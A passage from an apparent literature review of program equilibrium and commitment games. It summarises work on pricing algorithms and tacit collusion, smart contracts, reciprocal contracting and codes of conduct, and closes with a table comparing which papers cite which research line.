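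### Pricing algorithms that rivals can test

Economists who study pricing algorithms want to know whether sellers can keep prices high without an agreement, which could put them beyond the reach of antitrust law. Salcedo (2015), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, considered firms that commit to algorithms for a while but can revise them, and whose rivals may discover the algorithms over time. Salcedo found that collusion is inevitable within certain parameter ranges. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues objected that this result requires each algorithm to be able to "decode" the others while they stay unchanged.

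Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, gave a simple account of how decoding could work. Two sellers each have an algorithm that sets a price in response to the rival's. When a seller gets a chance to revise its algorithm, it first tries each possible price and watches how the rival's algorithm responds. With five prices this takes at most five price changes, and the cost is negligible if the algorithms react quickly.

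With only two prices, there are again four algorithms: always charge the competitive price, always charge the monopoly price, match the rival, or do the opposite. Each algorithm responds to the rival's last price, so two that match each other keep the starting price. The seller who revised most recently chooses that price.

One of Lamba and Zhuk's examples happens to use J. V. Howard's payoffs, with the monopoly price in place of cooperation. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B gets 1 whether it always charges that price too or matches A. But if B matches, A can switch to matching at the next revision and start at the monopoly price, after which both get 2. B therefore prefers to match, so it isn't an equilibrium for both sellers to always charge the competitive price.

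In an ordinary program game, mutual defection is always an equilibrium because both players submit their programs at the same time. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, sellers take turns choosing algorithms, so one can choose a conditional algorithm and wait for the other to respond.

This argument assumes that sellers consider only the rival's current algorithm and ignore how they got there. Economists call an equilibrium with this property *Markov perfect*. With the payoffs in the example, the monopoly price is the only long-run result under Lamba and Zhuk's conditions. With more than two prices, their theorem guarantees only that at least one seller eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more.

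If sellers can also respond to the history, the outcome depends on how often they revise. Let $\beta$ be the weight a seller puts on everything after the next revision. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, prove that the monopoly price is still the only outcome when $\beta$ is small enough. For the payoffs in the example, their condition is $\beta < 1/13$. Their computations suggest that the result also holds at $\beta = 0.4$, but at 0.85 constant competition is an equilibrium again.

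At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a $\beta$ of 0.4 means revising an algorithm about once every 30 years. Sellers who revise five times a year have a $\beta$ of about 0.99. The claim that collusion is inevitable for realistic sellers therefore depends on assuming that they ignore the past.

Lamba and Zhuk's 2022 paper builds on Salcedo and on Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 1988 model, in which firms take turns acting. It cites no work on program equilibrium or modal agents. Proofs about how an algorithm behaves would have added little, because an algorithm that responds only to the current price is a short table, and a rival can test every entry. Such proofs could be more useful for algorithms that remember past prices, since Lamba and Zhuk say a rival might never fully decipher those algorithms.

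*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which people write such rules themselves. Each participant designs a pricing algorithm, tests it in a sandbox and submits it to compete against someone else's, with no further changes allowed. This is close to a program game, except that the algorithms respond to each other's prices rather than each other's text.

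### Smart contracts in a fixed order

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) began *Game theory on the blockchain* with a setting that sounds much like a program game. Smart contracts are code that anyone can inspect, and the abstract mentions contracts "which can reason about each other". Yet none of the paper's 22 references belongs to either line.

They represent a contract as a *cut* in the game tree, the diagram of every way a game can unfold. A player who deploys a contract removes some of their own later moves. Players deploy contracts in a fixed order, and the first contract can depend on the second, but not the other way round. This order rules out an endless regress, as in Nigel Howard's metagames.

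With a single contract, the model is equivalent to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, in which a leading firm commits before its rival acts. With two contracts, the leader can commit to a rule for responding to the follower's commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader could use its contract to commit to cooperating only if the follower's contract also commits to cooperating. The follower then gets 2 by making that commitment and at most 1 otherwise.

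A leader can also use a contract to extort the follower. In one of Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's examples, the leader's best contract imposes an infinite loss on both players unless the follower accepts an outcome in which the follower gets −1 and the leader gets 1.

Their main results are about how hard it is to find the best contracts. If the players always know what has happened so far and only two of them have contracts, an algorithm can find the best contracts in time proportional to the number of points in the game tree times the number of endings. If players may lack some of that information, the problem is NP-complete even with three players and one contract, and it gets harder as more players have contracts.

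Modal agents would become relevant if the contracts had no fixed order and each could depend on the other. The model fixes the order, so there is no circular dependence for Löb's theorem to resolve. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) continues from this model, citing Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach alongside research on Stackelberg games.

### Work that began before 2014

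A paper published after January 2014 may have been developed years earlier. Peters's 2012 conference paper, *Reciprocal Mechanisms*, already contained an important part of the theory in *Reciprocal contracting* (Peters 2015). *Reciprocal contracting* clearly draws on the academic line, and the MaRDI index lists Kalai and coauthors, Forges, and Peters and Szentes among its references.

Peters studied organisers who compete by offering contracts when an economist can't see all the messages they exchange or tell which contracts are enforceable. Peters showed that a fairly weak condition on the unknown part of the game is enough to work out which outcomes are possible. The 2012 paper proved that these outcomes are the same as in a game where players offer contracts that refer to each other. Those contracts have the same role as readable programs.

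Celik and Peters found in 2016 that players who make such contracts among themselves can reach outcomes that a central organiser can't, if the organiser cannot punish people who refuse to take part. The players can do this because the contracts they offer can reveal part of their private information. Modal-agent theory did not cover private information in 2014, so Celik and Peters had little reason to use it.

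In Block and Levine's *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (2015), each player has a code of conduct and receives a private, possibly wrong signal about the other's intentions, rather than reading the other's program.

To see how a signal could replace a readable text, suppose two players use a code that cooperates unless the signal warns that the opponent's code is different. The warnings are independent. A player with the same code triggers one by mistake 10 per cent of the time, and a player with a different code triggers one with probability $p$. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, two players who keep to the code get 1.9 each. One who always defects gets

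$$3(1-p) + p = 3 - 2p.$$

A player therefore gains nothing by defecting if the signal detects at least 55 per cent of deviators. A much weaker signal would not deter defection in a single play. Block and Levine studied repeated games, where players also observe each other's behaviour imperfectly, and proved a result like a folk theorem that holds even when the signal about intentions is weak.

According to Block and Levine's 2012 working paper, its first version dates from November 2010, so this project also began before the modal-agent papers. Block and Levine later applied codes of conduct to games that people play through computer programs. Proofs could matter in that application, but the general theory requires only a signal, however a player obtains it.

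### The citations side by side

The table combines papers from these fields with six that draw on both lines:

| Paper | Field and place of publication | Academic line | Modal-agent line | What the citations are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2015 | Contract theory, *Journal of Economic Theory* | Yes | Not established | Earlier theorems on commitment and contracts |
| **Critch, 2016** | Logic, *Journal of Symbolic Logic* (2019) | Yes | Yes | Contrast with text comparison; source of the problem |
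| **Oesterheld, 2018** | Game theory, *Theory and Decision* | Yes | Yes | The program game; cooperation by proof |
| Bastianello and Ismail, 2021 | Game theory, workshop at a conference on multi-agent systems (2022) | Yes | No | Earlier models of conditional commitment |
| Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021 | Computer science, International Symposium on Algorithmic Game Theory | No | No | – |
| Lamba and Zhuk, 2022 version | Economics, preprint | No | No | – |
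| **Critch and colleagues, 2022** | AI, preprint | Yes | Yes | Definitions of the games; method of proof |
| **DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023** | AI, AAAI conference | Yes | Yes | Theorems to extend; brief mention of proofs |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | AI, AAAI conference (2025) | Yes | Yes | Folk theorem to match; rival method |
| Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025 | Economics, preprint | Yes | No | Earlier models; criticism of exact copies |
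| **Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025** | AI, preprint | Yes | Yes | Background |

The table can't show how common each pattern is, because the search started from particular fields and authors and did not cover everyone who cites Tennenholtz or Kalai and coauthors. The two clear cases do show that some papers cite only the academic line.

A missing citation is also weak evidence that an author hadn't heard of a work. Authors leave out work because it seems too distant, space is short, or a paper they cite already covers it. Gudmundsson and Hougaard, for example, cite two papers that discuss cooperation by proof.

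Authors also fail to cite work much closer to their own. Gudmundsson and Hougaard don't cite Bastianello and Ismail, who had proved the same two-player theorem four years earlier. Neither paper cites van der Hoek and colleagues, whose stable outcomes follow the same principle, though all three papers cite Tennenholtz.
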